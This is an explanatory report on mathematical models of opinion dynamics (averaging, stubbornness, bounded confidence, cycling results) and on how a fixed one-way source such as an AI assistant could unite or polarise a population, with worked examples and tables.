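# One-Way Influence from AI Assistants and the Polarisation of Opinion

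## How opinions spread in a network, and what counts as polarisation

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's opinions change as they influence one another. Researchers build small mathematical models of a group whose members exchange opinions over many rounds, and look at where the opinions settle. The field goes back to a model that J. R. P. French published in 1956, and now includes work from sociology, statistics, physics, economics and control engineering. In the models relevant here, an opinion is a person's position on one question, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. On nuclear power, for example, 0 might mean closing every station and 1 might mean building many more.

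An AI assistant is an unusual member of a network because it talks with millions of people, and no single one of them noticeably changes what it tells the next. Hearing from the same assistant should make people more alike. But people who find its views too far from their own might ignore it, and so lose touch with those who listen. Some models show the population converging and others show it dividing, depending on the modeller's assumptions about when people listen and on what the modeller counts as polarisation.

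A network model shows each participant as a point and each channel of influence as an arrow. The arrow runs from the influencer to the listener, so an arrow from A to B means that A's opinion helps determine B's next opinion. If no arrow runs back from B to A, the link is one-way. *A Formal Model for Polarization under Confirmation Bias in Social Networks* (Alvim, Amorim and colleagues, 2023) draws its arrows in this direction. Many papers draw them from the listener to the source instead, including *Opinion dynamics*, the large review by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026). The convention matters because a point with arrows going out to everyone influences everyone under the first convention but is influenced by everyone under the second.

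### Repeated averaging

The simplest rule for listening carries the name of the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. In every round, each person replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's current opinions, their own included:

xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j. The weights are never negative, and each person's weights add up to 1.

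Three people, Ana, Ben and Cleo, start with opinions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Ana and Cleo each give half of their weight to themselves and half to Ben. Ben gives half to himself and a quarter to each of the others. After one round their opinions are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60, and after two rounds they are 0.375, 0.45 and 0.525. Ben stays at 0.45 from then on, while Ana and Cleo halve their distance from him in every round, so the group converges on 0.45. This is slightly below the plain average of the starting opinions, 0.467, because Ana and Cleo both listen to Ben, which makes his starting opinion count for half of the outcome and theirs for a quarter each.

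DeGroot's rule, with its fixed weights, tends to produce this kind of agreement unless some groups are isolated from others. *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) shows that a group reaches consensus from every possible starting point if and only if, after enough rounds, any two people take some account of the same person, directly or through others. Two groups that never listen to each other fail this condition, and each settles on its own agreement.

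Real communities split, which early models of opinion averaging failed to explain. Robert Abelson, surveying the models available in 1964, found that nearly all of them led to universal agreement. He asked "what on earth one must assume in order to generate the bimodal outcome" (one with two peaks) that field studies of divided towns had reported. *Bounded confidence opinion dynamics*, a 2024 survey by Bernardo, Altafini and colleagues, treats Abelson's puzzle as a main reason the field exists. Averaging may still be a reasonable starting point. The survey cites recent experiments with small groups, and data from large social media platforms, in which people's later opinions behave roughly like weighted averages of earlier ones, although the weights are difficult to recover. Something has to be added to averaging to explain the splits, and the literature offers two main candidates.

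### Stubbornness

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen let people hold on to where they began. In their model, person i has a stubbornness λᵢ between 0 and 1, which is the weight that person keeps on their original opinion at every update:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ)[wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)]

With λ at 0 for everyone, this is DeGroot's rule again. (Starnini and colleagues use the letter λ for the opposite quantity, susceptibility, so a λ of 0.9 in their review is a stubbornness of 0.1.)

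If Ana, Ben and Cleo each have a stubbornness of 0.5 and the rest of the example stays the same, their opinions now settle at 0.275, 0.425 and 0.675. The distance between Ana and Cleo shrinks from 0.6 to 0.4 and stays there, however long they keep talking. Social influence has moved all three, but they still disagree.

If only Cleo is stubborn, even slightly, all three end at 0.8, her starting point. Nothing ties Ana and Ben to their own first opinions, so Cleo's small but permanent pull eventually brings them to hers. Hegselmann and Krause prove more generally that, given enough links between people, a group with some stubborn members reaches consensus only if those members agreed from the start. A participant with λ = 1 never moves and becomes a fixed source, which is the obvious way to represent an assistant in one of these models.

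Hegselmann and Krause also reprint a four-person example from Friedkin and Johnsen in which people differ in how stubborn they are. Their opinions start at 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.85 on a scale of 0 to 1. The person at 0.75 ignores everybody, and the other three have a stubbornness between 0.2 and 0.3. They end at about 0.60, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.75. The person who never moves has pulled the two low opinions most of the way up and the high one down, but a gap of 0.15 remains.

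This only partly solves Abelson's puzzle. Bernardo and colleagues point out that the Friedkin-Johnsen rule typically leaves each person with a different final opinion, as it does with Ana, Ben and Cleo, so people disagree without forming two camps.

### Bounded confidence

The other addition is bounded confidence, which means that a person is moved only by opinions within a set distance of their own. This distance is the confidence range, ε. Deffuant, Neau and colleagues published one of the two standard versions in 2000, in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*. They reasoned that people whose views lie too far apart do not discuss them, perhaps because they fail to understand each other, because their interests conflict, or because of social pressure.

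In the version of Hegselmann and Krause, everybody updates at the same moment, and each person moves to the plain average of all opinions within range:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1/Nᵢ) × the sum of xⱼ(t) over every person j with |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε

Nᵢ is the number of people within person i's range in that round, including person i. The formula is like DeGroot's with equal weights, except that the weights depend on the opinions, so the network changes from round to round as people move into or out of each other's range.

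Six people, spaced evenly from 0 to 1, are enough to show the consequences. With ε = 0.1 nobody has a neighbour within range, nobody moves, and six separate opinions remain for good. With ε = 0.4 all six agree on 0.5 after three rounds. The interesting case lies between, at ε = 0.2, where each person can just hear the next one along:

| Round | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Person 6 |
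|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.233 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.767 | 0.850 |
| 3 | 0.192 | 0.261 | 0.411 | 0.589 | 0.739 | 0.808 |
| 4 | 0.226 | 0.288 | 0.420 | 0.580 | 0.712 | 0.774 |
| 5 | 0.312 | 0.312 | 0.379 | 0.621 | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| 6 | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0.666 | 0.666 | 0.666 |

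At the start, all six people are connected, directly or through others they listen to. The people at the ends have neighbours on one side only, so they move inwards first. For four rounds the whole group seems to be converging. By round 4, however, person 1 has come within range of person 3, who now listens to two people with lower opinions and only one with a higher opinion. Person 3 drops to 0.379, person 4 rises by the same amount because the arrangement is symmetrical, and the distance between them grows to 0.243. This is more than ε, so they stop listening to each other, and the group splits into two halves that settle at 0.334 and 0.666.

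Hegselmann and Krause found the same mechanism in much larger groups. People at the extremes move inwards, opinions cluster there, and the clusters draw people out of the thinly populated middle. If everyone has the same range, a gap wider than that range never closes, because nobody on one side listens to anybody on the other. In single runs with 625 random starting opinions, a range of 0.01 left 38 separate opinions, 0.15 left two camps and 0.25 produced consensus. Fifty new runs at each of forty ranges gave the same broad sequence.

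In the model of Deffuant and colleagues, which usually goes by the names of Deffuant and his co-author Weisbuch, people meet in random pairs. If persons i and j meet and their opinions differ by no more than ε, both move towards each other:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + μ[xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)]

xⱼ(t+1) = xⱼ(t) + μ[xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)]

If the difference is larger, neither moves. The number μ sets the size of the step, up to 0.5, at which the pair meet exactly halfway. (Starnini and colleagues let a difference of exactly ε count as within range, as Hegselmann and Krause do; the original paper required a smaller one.)

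In this model, the order in which people happen to meet can change the number of groups that remain. With the same six people, ε = 0.2 and μ = 0.5, the two in the middle, at 0.4 and 0.6, might meet first. Both would move to 0.5, which is 0.3 away from their nearest neighbours, and the population must then end in three pairs, at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If the first meetings are instead between 0.2 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.8, four groups remain, at 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Simultaneous averaging produced two groups.

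In large populations, the effects of chance mostly average out. Deffuant and colleagues found that the number of sizeable groups depends chiefly on the range, ε, and is roughly 1/(2ε), because surviving groups need to be about 2ε apart and about ε from either end of the scale. A range of 0.1 thus gives about five groups, and a range of 0.2 about two. This count excludes remnants of a few per cent near 0 and 1. The remnants became more noticeable when the simulated people occupied a 29-by-29 grid and could meet only their four neighbours. A wide range still produced one large majority, but it left isolated extremists whom none of their neighbours could influence.

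As ε grows, people generally go from settling into many groups to settling into one. Starnini and colleagues describe this transition as irregular in the Hegselmann-Krause model, so a slightly larger ε does not always mean fewer groups. In the pairwise model, the step size can matter too. When people move in small steps, those in the middle stay there longer and can act as a bridge for others who would otherwise have ended up at the edges.

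Much of this seems to depend on the sharp cut-off. Alvim and colleagues studied a gentler bias, in which people discount an opinion more the further it is from their own, and ignore it only when it is at the opposite end of the scale. In their model, polarisation always dies out in the long run if everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through others, and the population does not start out entirely at the two extremes. This is no longer guaranteed if someone receives no influence. Completely ignoring distant views can therefore be enough to split a well-connected population in which everyone listens to someone, but discounting them is not enough by itself.

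Researchers in this field don't regard the cut-off as a realistic description of how people think. Deffuant and colleagues concede that they have no reason to think everyone's range is the same, or that it is mutual within a pair. Krishnagopal and Porter (2025), in *Bounded-confidence models of opinion dynamics with neighborhood effects*, list properties of the equal-range model, including that people never swap places on the scale and that splits are permanent, and note that real opinions clearly don't behave this way. Unequal ranges also produce one-way influence between ordinary people, and an assistant is an extreme case of this. For example, someone with a range of 0.3 is influenced by a neighbour whose opinion is 0.2 away, but if that neighbour has a range of 0.1, they aren't influenced in return.

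### What polarisation is, and what it is not

In this report, polarisation means that a population ends up in two large groups with clearly separate opinions. Fragmentation means that it ends up in three or more such groups, and consensus means that it ends up in one. Krishnagopal and Porter distinguish the three outcomes in the same way. The six people in the table polarised at ε = 0.2 and fragmented at ε = 0.1.

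Other writers define these terms differently, which causes confusion. Hegselmann and Krause treat consensus and polarisation as special cases of fragmentation. Starnini and colleagues call a population polarised only if most people are near the two ends of the scale and few are in the middle, so groups at 0.334 and 0.666 would hardly qualify. Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) distinguish nine senses of the word in *Understanding Polarization*. One of these is the number of groups, so what one author calls fragmentation, another calls greater polarisation.

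Three other things are often called polarisation. One is a shared shift, in which the whole population moves in one direction without the gap between its groups widening. Hegselmann and Krause produced something close to this by giving everyone a wider range towards 1 than towards 0. Once the ranges were large enough, people still reached consensus, but well above the middle of the scale. If an assistant moved an entire country from 0.4 to 0.5 on some question, the effect could matter a great deal politically without polarising anyone. The psychological term "group polarization" adds to the confusion, because it means that the members of a discussion group all become more extreme in the direction they already favoured.

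Extremity is the distance of opinions from the neutral point, and Starnini and colleagues note that it does not depend on which side of that point they fall. A population in which everyone stands at 1 is as extreme as one split evenly between 0 and 1, but the first has no polarisation and the second has the maximum.

Polarisation can also mean hostility between camps, which political scientists call affective polarisation. People can loathe the other side while differing little on the issues, or get along despite wide differences. Bramson and colleagues cite Thomas Jefferson's complaint in 1797 that lifelong friends now crossed the street to avoid meeting. The four rules above cannot predict this hostility because they contain only opinions and weights, with no variable for dislike.

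### Three measures that disagree

Even with a fixed definition, researchers have to choose how to measure how polarised a population is when it falls between the clear cases. The studies of AI use different measures, and the choice of measure can reverse a result. Imagine two towns of ten people, each with two parties of five members.

In Town A, all five members of one party stand at 0.3 and all five members of the other at 0.7. In Town B, eight people stand at 0.5, one stands at 0 and one at 1. The two outliers belong to opposite parties, so one party averages 0.4 and the other 0.6.

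| Measure | Town A | Town B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of all opinions | 0.20 | 0.22 | Town B |
| Number of separate opinion groups | 2 | 3 | Town B |
| Gap between the party averages | 0.40 | 0.20 | Town A |

By the definition, Town A is polarised and Town B is close to consensus, with two dissenters. Only the gap between the averages ranks Town A as more polarised than Town B.

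The standard deviation measures how far opinions typically lie from the overall average. It squares the distances, so a couple of outliers can outweigh two solid camps, and it doesn't show whether the people in between are bunched or scattered. Counting groups has a different flaw, which is that a lone dissenter counts as much as half a town. Starnini and colleagues describe a correction, the effective number of opinions, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of each group. By this measure, Town A still scores 2 and Town B falls to about 1.5.

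The gap between averages gives the right result for the towns because it is calculated using known party membership. Bramson and colleagues stress the importance of how camps are defined. Camps can be defined by something outside the opinion data, such as party membership, or by clusters in the opinions themselves, and the two methods can give very different pictures of the same population. Parties with a wide gap between their averages can also overlap heavily. Each party's members may be spread over most of the scale, and the population as a whole may have a single peak in the middle.

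Economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray designed a measure in 1994 that tries to capture camps directly, and Alvim and colleagues use it for their model. It adds up the distances between all pairs of groups and gives extra weight to large groups:

P = K × the sum of pᵢ^(1+α) × pⱼ × |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs of groups i and j

The share of people in group i is pᵢ, K is a scaling constant, and α sets how much group size matters. With α = 1, and K chosen so that the highest possible score is 1, Town A scores 0.40 and Town B about 0.30, which is the sensible order. But real opinions rarely coincide, so someone must also decide which people form a group. Alvim and colleagues sort opinions into five equal bins, so a population spread between 0.41 and 0.59 scores zero. Starnini and colleagues doubt that the field will ever settle on one number, and given examples like these it's hard to see how it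 could.

The measures can mislead about how a population changes over time, as well as about which of two populations is more polarised. Bramson and colleagues distinguish being polarised from becoming polarised, and show that for any two of their nine senses of polarisation, one can rise while the other stays flat or falls. Between round 0 and round 6, the standard deviation of the six people's opinions at ε = 0.2 falls from 0.34 to 0.17, the number of separate opinions falls from six to two, and the gap between the average of the lower three and that of the upper three falls from 0.60 to 0.33. The population is less divided by all three measures, but it began as a chain in which everyone could reach everyone through intermediaries and ended as two camps that will never influence each other again.

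Most experiments with AI follow people too briefly to observe final outcomes of this sort, so they measure how the gap between groups changes. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment on decisions that people made after chatting with an AI model, sorts participants by whether they initially leaned up or down. It takes the effect of the chat on the average choice of those who leaned up and subtracts the effect on those who leaned down, in units of the standard deviation among people who had no chat. A positive number means that the chat widened the gap between the two groups. If the chat moved both groups up by 0.3, the measure would be zero, although both groups had shifted. If it moved those who leaned up by 0.3 and those who leaned down by 0.1, the measure would be plus 0.2, although both groups had moved in the same direction. A result of zero is therefore evidence against a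 widening gap, but it does not show whether the assistant changed people's minds.

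## What changes when influence runs only one way

Influence between two people can run one way for two reasons. The network may have no return link, as when a viewer listens every evening to a newsreader who never hears the viewer. Or the two people may have unequal confidence ranges, as in the earlier example of a person with a range of 0.3 whose neighbour has a range of 0.1. The two cases look the same in a single round but lead to different outcomes.

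In an example where both people follow the Hegselmann-Krause rule, the person with the wider range starts at 0.5 and the neighbour at 0.7. In the first round, the first person moves to 0.6 and the neighbour stays at 0.7. They are now only 0.1 apart, which is within the neighbour's range too, so the influence becomes mutual and both move to 0.65 in the next round. If the first person can never influence the neighbour, the neighbour stays at 0.7 and the first person moves to 0.6, 0.65, 0.675 and so on, halving the remaining distance every round.

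*Cycles of Arbitrary Period in Multidimensional Heterogeneous Hegselmann–Krause Dynamics* (Proskurnikov and Zabarianska, 2026) proves that the first pattern holds for any two people with ranges above zero. If either hears the other at the start, they reach exact agreement after a finite number of rounds. Something similar happens in large groups when people meet in random pairs. *Convergence of the Heterogeneous Deffuant-Weisbuch Model* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2024) shows that their opinions settle with probability one, however unequal their ranges, and that any two people end up either in agreement or at least as far apart as the wider of their ranges. Borderline cases aside, no one-way links remain, so one-way influence that comes from unequal ranges is often temporary.

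An assistant fits the first description, the missing return link, because a user's opinion doesn't change what the assistant tells the next user, however close the user's and assistant's positions are. (Retraining on users' conversations would create a slower return link.) Modellers often represent a fixed source as a participant with a confidence range of zero, which gives the right behaviour but can make an assistant look like a very narrow-minded person. Users still have confidence ranges of their own and may ignore an assistant whose answers are too far from their opinions. A realistic model may therefore need both kinds of one-way influence, the first between the assistant and its users and the second among the users.

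### The average no longer stays put

In the pairwise model of Deffuant and colleagues, mutual influence keeps the population's average opinion constant. Whenever two people meet, one moves up by as much as the other moves down, so the sum of their opinions doesn't change, and the order of meetings doesn't affect the average.

Two-way influence severely limits how far any one participant can shift the average opinion. Suppose 1,000 people have an average opinion of 0.4, all are within range of a source at 0.7, and the step size μ is 0.1. If the source is fixed and everyone meets it once, the average rises by 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.4), to 0.43, and the process can be repeated any number of times. If the source had to move as well, it would lose as much as the others gained in total. It could lose at most 0.7 before reaching the bottom of the scale, so the average of the 1,000 could rise by at most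 0.0007. A fixed source has no such limit, which is probably the most important practical difference between an assistant and a very talkative person.

Making the network's links directed does not by itself remove the constraint. Gandica, del Castillo-Mussot and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous opinion model in small world directed networks*, simulated the pairwise model on networks of 100 and 200 people. They placed people in a circle, linked them to their nearest neighbours and rewired some of the links at random to people further away. For the directed version, they replaced each two-way link with an arrow in a random direction, and they averaged the results over 100 runs.

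At wide confidence ranges, the directed networks ended with more separate opinions than the undirected ones, because more people were isolated. At narrow ranges, they ended with slightly fewer. The directed networks settled much faster, which gave people who had left the middle of the scale less chance to return. At ranges below about 0.3, some of the middle groups vanished. The amount of random rewiring made little difference in either case.

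These results are less informative about one-way influence than the title suggests. In the simulation, an arrow determines whom a person can pick as a partner, but once two people meet, both change their opinions. Gandica and colleagues accordingly found that the average opinion stayed the same in directed networks too, and they attribute this to the symmetrical step. They report this for each final group separately, but the equations guarantee it only for the whole population, since someone may interact with a person who later joins a different group. They tested something closer to a shortage of contacts than to a source that influences people without being influenced by them.

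### Opinions may take for ever to settle

The second guarantee of the Hegselmann-Krause model with equal ranges is that everyone stops changing their opinion after a finite number of rounds, as the six people in the earlier table did after round 6. Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove in *On the Convergence of the Hegselmann-Krause System* (2012) that the number of rounds grows no faster than the cube of the number of people.

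Equal ranges matter here mainly because they make listening mutual. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2018) gives a more general condition. Suppose everyone always keeps some minimum weight on their own opinion, any weight given to another person is either zero or above that minimum, and whenever A gives weight to B, B gives some weight to A. Then opinions always settle, even if the network changes in every round, and two people who keep interacting end up agreeing. The two weights can differ, so B can give A a weight of 0.01 and receive 0.9. Without the return weight, most known tests for whether opinions settle cover only groups that are heading for consensus.

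When fixed sources are added to a population with equal ranges, opinions still settle, but they may no longer do so in a finite number of rounds. Chazelle and Wang (2015), in *Inertial Hegselmann-Krause Systems*, proved that they settle, as simulations had suggested for years. The proof squares the distance that each person moves in each round and adds up the squares over all people and all rounds. With n participants and a common range of ε, this total can never exceed n²ε²/4, even if some of the participants never move. For six people with a range of 0.2, the limit is 0.36. A population that cycled would repeat the same moves for ever and eventually exceed the limit, so it cannot cycle. Settling can be gradual, as with the person who keeps halving the distance to 0.7, and Chazelle and Wang have no general bound on how long opinions take to get close to their final values.

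### One-way links that do and do not prevent agreement

A network can have many one-way links and still reach consensus. Alvim and colleagues illustrate this with six people and the statement "vaccines are safe". In their model, people give less weight to opinions far from their own but don't ignore them. Three opponents start at 0, 0.07 and 0.13, and three supporters at 0.80, 0.87 and 0.93. The example's three versions have the same starting opinions but different links.

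In the first version, influence mostly runs one way. The firmest opponent listens closely to the firmest supporter and is not directly influenced by the other two opponents. By about round 8, this person has moved from 0 to above 0.6, past several of the others. By about round 20, all six are between 0.2 and 0.4.

The second version adds a return link of equal weight for each existing link. The firmest opponent now also hears the other two opponents, whose views count for more because they are similar, and never becomes a supporter. The group's views converge sooner, by about round 8, and are less opposed to vaccines than in the first version.

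For the third version, Alvim and colleagues return to the first network and reverse two of its arrows. The number of one-way links stays the same, but nobody now influences two of the people, whose opinions are at 0.07 and 0.87. Those two opinions never change, so the group never agrees, although its polarisation falls considerably.

The outcome therefore depends on whether influence can return to its source by some route, however long. *A Multi-Agent Model for Polarization under Confirmation Bias in Social Networks* (Alvim, Amorim and colleagues, 2021) calls a network strongly connected if influence can travel by some route from every person to every other. It proves the result mentioned earlier, that everyone in such a network ends up agreeing unless every person starts at either 0 or 1.

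The proof tracks the highest and lowest opinions. Since people only ever move towards one another, the highest cannot rise and the lowest cannot fall. In a strongly connected network of n people, the lowest opinion affects everybody within n − 1 rounds, so it pulls the highest down by at least a fixed amount each time. If a gap remained for ever, these reductions would eventually add up to more than the whole scale. But for six people, the guaranteed reduction is at most 1/7,776 of the remaining gap every five rounds, so the theorem gives little information about how quickly opinions converge.

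An assistant with no return links breaks the condition, because no chain of influence leads into it. Alvim and colleagues also show that if polarisation persists in their model, at least one of four things must be true:

- some people influence others more than others influence them, or less;
- part of the population has no contact with the rest;
- everyone started at 0 or 1;
- opinions converged on a boundary between two of the bins used to measure polarisation.

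The first condition clearly applies to an assistant. But the listed conditions are necessary, not sufficient, and members of a network with very unequal influence may still agree, as long as the network is strongly connected.

A population can also lose the guarantee of consensus without dividing into camps. Alvim and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, two of whom strongly influenced everyone else and listened to nobody, like two dominant media companies with opposed agendas. The other 998 started with opinions spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all gathered at 0.5. Measured polarisation stayed above zero only because the two influencers never moved. People in this model never stop listening altogether, so the result might differ with a sharp cut-off.

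One-way links also affect which opinion a group settles on when it does agree. Alvim and colleagues prove that people converge on the plain average of their starting opinions if links are reciprocal and everyone has the same number of contacts. The six people in the vaccine example start with an average of 0.467, but they settle below 0.4 in the mostly one-way version.

### Six people who never settle

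People with unequal ranges do not always settle in the Hegselmann-Krause model. In October 2026, *Heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics Need Not Converge* (Etesami and Touri, 2026) gave an example of six people who return to their starting opinions every ten rounds, forever. The example disproved a conjecture Jan Lorenz made in 2007, which simulations had seemed to support.

Persons 1 and 6 are at 0 and 1 and have a range of only 0.001. Nobody ever comes that close to them, so they hear only themselves and act as fixed anchors. Persons 2 and 5 start at about 0.139 and 0.861 and have a range of 0.25. Persons 3 and 4 start at 0.4 and 0.6 and have a range of 0.59. The opinions are always symmetrical about 0.5, with person 5 mirroring person 2 and person 4 mirroring person 3, so it is enough to follow persons 2 and 3.

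| Round | Person 2 | Person 3 | Does person 2 hear person 3? | Does person 3 hear person 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.139 | 0.400 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.400 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.400 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.400 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.400 | No | No |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.252 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 0.086 | 0.251 | Yes | No |
| 7 | 0.112 | 0.271 | Yes | No |
| 8 | 0.128 | 0.278 | Yes | No |
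| 9 | 0.135 | 0.282 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 0.139 | 0.400 | No | Yes |

At round 0, person 2 is 0.261 away from person 3, just out of range, and hears only the anchor at 0, so person 2's opinion halves every round. Person 3 has a much wider range and hears everyone except the anchor at 1. By symmetry, those five opinions always add up to 2, so their average is 0.4 and person 3 stays there.

Meanwhile, person 5 drifts towards the anchor at 1, just as person 2 drifts towards 0. By round 4, person 5 has reached 0.991, which is 0.591 from person 3 and just out of range. Person 3's average therefore no longer includes one of the two high opinions. The remaining four opinions are 0, 0.009, 0.4 and 0.6, so person 3 drops to their average, 0.252.

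This brings person 3 within 0.25 of person 2, who now has someone other than the anchor to listen to. Person 2's opinion rises from 0.004 to 0.086, 0.112, 0.128 and 0.135, and person 5's falls from the other end by the same amounts. At round 9, person 5 is back within person 3's range, and person 3 jumps to 0.4, out of person 2's range again. Person 2 reaches 0.139 in the same round, and the cycle repeats.

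The cycle needs the anchors, because without anyone immovable at the ends of the range of opinions, the people there would move inwards and the swings would shrink. Proskurnikov and Zabarianska prove that in any cycle, with any number of people, those at the two ends never move and hear only people who share their exact position. An average cannot be lower than the lowest opinion in it, so the lowest opinion in the population can never fall. In a cycle it cannot rise either, since it could not come back down. Somebody must therefore hold the lowest opinion in every round, and a person can only end up with that opinion by averaging opinions that all equal it. The same argument applies to the highest opinion.

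If persons 2 to 5 all had the same range, they would settle despite the anchors, by the theorem of Chazelle and Wang. The example combines the two origins of one-way influence. The anchors behave as fixed sources, and the others have unequal ranges, so they start and stop hearing one another at different times. Person 3, for instance, hears person 2 in every round, but person 2 hears person 3 in only half of them.

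The cycle continues even if the starting numbers change slightly. Etesami and Touri show that person 2 can start anywhere from 0.139 to 0.140, with person 5 in the mirror position, and the same pattern of listening follows. Every ten rounds, the distance from the exact cycle shrinks by a factor of 1,024.

### Other ways of failing to settle

Etesami and Touri built on a paper from earlier the same month, *Non-freezing of the proximity digraph and non-pseudostable convergence* (Hegarty, Ognissanti and Wedin, 2026). That paper gave counterexamples to two supporting conjectures and one theorem in a 2012 plan for proving that opinions always settle. The three mathematicians obtained the counterexamples by prompting the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 and checked them by hand.

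In one of these examples, the opinions of seven people settle, but who listens to whom keeps changing. On a scale of 0 to 1, the middle person stays at 0.5 with a range of 0.071, and the nearest neighbours approach 0.429 and 0.571, which are exactly that distance away. The neighbours overshoot these values in every round, each time by a sixth of the previous amount, so the middle person hears both of them in every second round and neither in between.

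A related model gives each person a range of influence instead of a range of confidence, so whether A affects B depends on how far A's influence reaches, regardless of B's tolerance. Hegarty, Ognissanti and Wedin (2026), in *Non-convergence in heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause dynamics*, found that opinions can cycle endlessly in this model too. Their example has 53 people who start in five groups. Three of the groups, with a total of 17 people, never move. The other two, of 32 and 4 people, approach a cycle of 55 rounds. With opinions rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the group of 32 climbs from about 0.37 to 0.48 over 47 rounds and falls back in eight.

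Proskurnikov and Zabarianska prove that four people can never cycle under bounded confidence. Five can if they hold opinions on three questions at once, but whether five can cycle on a single question is still open. In their simplest example, four of the five can be fixed sources. The first source answers 0 to all three questions, and each of the others answers 1 to a different question and 0 to the remaining two. The fifth participant is a person who adds up their disagreement with each source over the three questions and ignores any source with a total above 1.17.

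When this person is at 0.11 on every question, the total disagreement is 0.33 with the first source and 1.11 with each of the others. All four are within range, so the person averages them with their own opinion and moves to 0.22 on every question. The disagreement with each of the last three sources is then 1.22, which is out of range. The person now hears only the first source, moves halfway towards it, and returns to 0.11. Whether a person ever settles among several fixed sources can therefore depend on how they weigh disagreements on different questions against each other. This does not contradict Chazelle and Wang, whose theorem uses straight-line distance.

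These results add detail to a more general analysis published more than a decade earlier. *The Dynamics of Influence Systems* (Chazelle, 2012) studies a much broader class of models, in which participants choose whom to listen to by almost any rule and then move to a weighted average of those opinions. Such systems settle into consensus, polarisation or fragmentation if listening is always mutual. Otherwise, they can cycle or even behave chaotically, so that the slightest difference in starting opinions eventually changes how opinions develop. Chaos is rare, however. If people treat almost identical opinions as identical, then after an arbitrarily small random change to the thresholds, a system almost surely ends in a fixed state or a cycle.

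The cycles can be extremely long. Chazelle describes a chain in which the first two participants are fixed, the third alternates between two positions, and each later one moves only when those before it reach a certain state. With n participants the cycle lasts 2ⁿ⁻² rounds, which is 1,024 rounds for 12 participants and about 268 million for 30. People in such a system would, in his words, be "forever recycling the same opinions in the same order", and might never notice. The listening rules in this construction are artificial. Chazelle suggested that bounded confidence with unequal ranges might be better behaved, but the six-person example shows that it can cycle too.

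### What endless cycling would mean for real opinion

Public opinion is unlikely to repeat itself every ten rounds. A round has no fixed length in days or weeks, and the cycle depends on everyone updating at the same moment. Real conversations are much closer to random meetings between pairs. When people with the same unequal ranges meet that way, their opinions settle with probability one, by the result of Chen and colleagues. It is also unknown how often cycling occurs when everyone does update together. Hegarty and colleagues expect randomly chosen starting opinions to produce it with a probability above zero, but nobody has estimated that probability.

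Random meetings help less when the sources are fixed. The proof by Chen and colleagues requires everyone to have a range above zero, so that even the most stubborn participant eventually gives way to someone who comes close enough. If a person hears two fixed sources, at 0 and 1, in random order and moves halfway towards each one they hear, their opinion follows no cycle but never settles. From 0.5 it moves to 0.25 or 0.75, and it keeps changing after that.

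In the six-person example, the measured effect of an assistant would depend on what a study measured and when. Opinions keep changing even though no source changes its position and nobody receives new evidence. The average opinion is 0.5 in every round, so a poll that reported only the average would show no change. However, the gap between the average of the lower three people and that of the upper three widens from 0.64 to 0.83 over the first five rounds, then narrows to 0.64 again over the next five. A study that covered only the first half would find polarisation growing, and one that covered only the second half would find it shrinking. Slow settling can also mislead. Chen and colleagues show that with small steps and certain unequal ranges, a population can take arbitrarily long to get near its final state, even when it is sure to reach it.

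A single assistant can hold only one end of the scale in place. A population's opinions on one question can cycle only if someone immovable is also at the other end and the people in between have different ranges. If all the users have the same range, Chazelle and Wang's theorem rules out cycling, and the remaining questions are where the users settle and how many groups they form.

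## A single source with a fixed opinion

An assistant that gives everyone the same answer might unite a population or divide it. In the models, the outcome depends mainly on whether people keep listening to a source they disagree with.

### A source that everyone always heeds

In the simplest case, nobody ever stops listening. In every round, each person gives the source a weight of β and the rest of their weight to the people they hear, themselves included:

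new opinion = β × source + (1 − β) × average of the people they hear

The source weight β is the share of a person's updated opinion that comes from the assistant and not from other people.

Let d be the largest distance between anyone's opinion and the source's. Any average of people's opinions is then at most d from the source's too. Each update multiplies that distance by 1 − β, so after one round nobody is more than (1 − β)d away, and after t rounds nobody is more than (1 − β)ᵗd away. With β = 0.1, the largest distance falls below a tenth of its starting value within 22 rounds. With β = 0.01 this can take 230 rounds, but everyone's opinion still converges to the source's.

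The argument holds no matter who listens to whom. Two groups that never communicate with each other would still end up with the same opinion. *Optimizing Influence Campaigns* (Chen and Zaman, 2025) gives the same result for DeGroot's averaging rule with one participant whose opinion never changes. People don't even need to hear the source directly. *Emergence of Polarization in a Sigmoidal Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics* (Brooks, Chodrow and Porter, 2022) describes an averaging model on a connected network in which the final opinions depend only on the participants whose opinions never change, not on where anyone else started. If there is only one such participant, everyone ends up with that participant's opinion.

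A single source that everyone always heeds therefore cannot polarise a population in the long run, but this conclusion has three limits.

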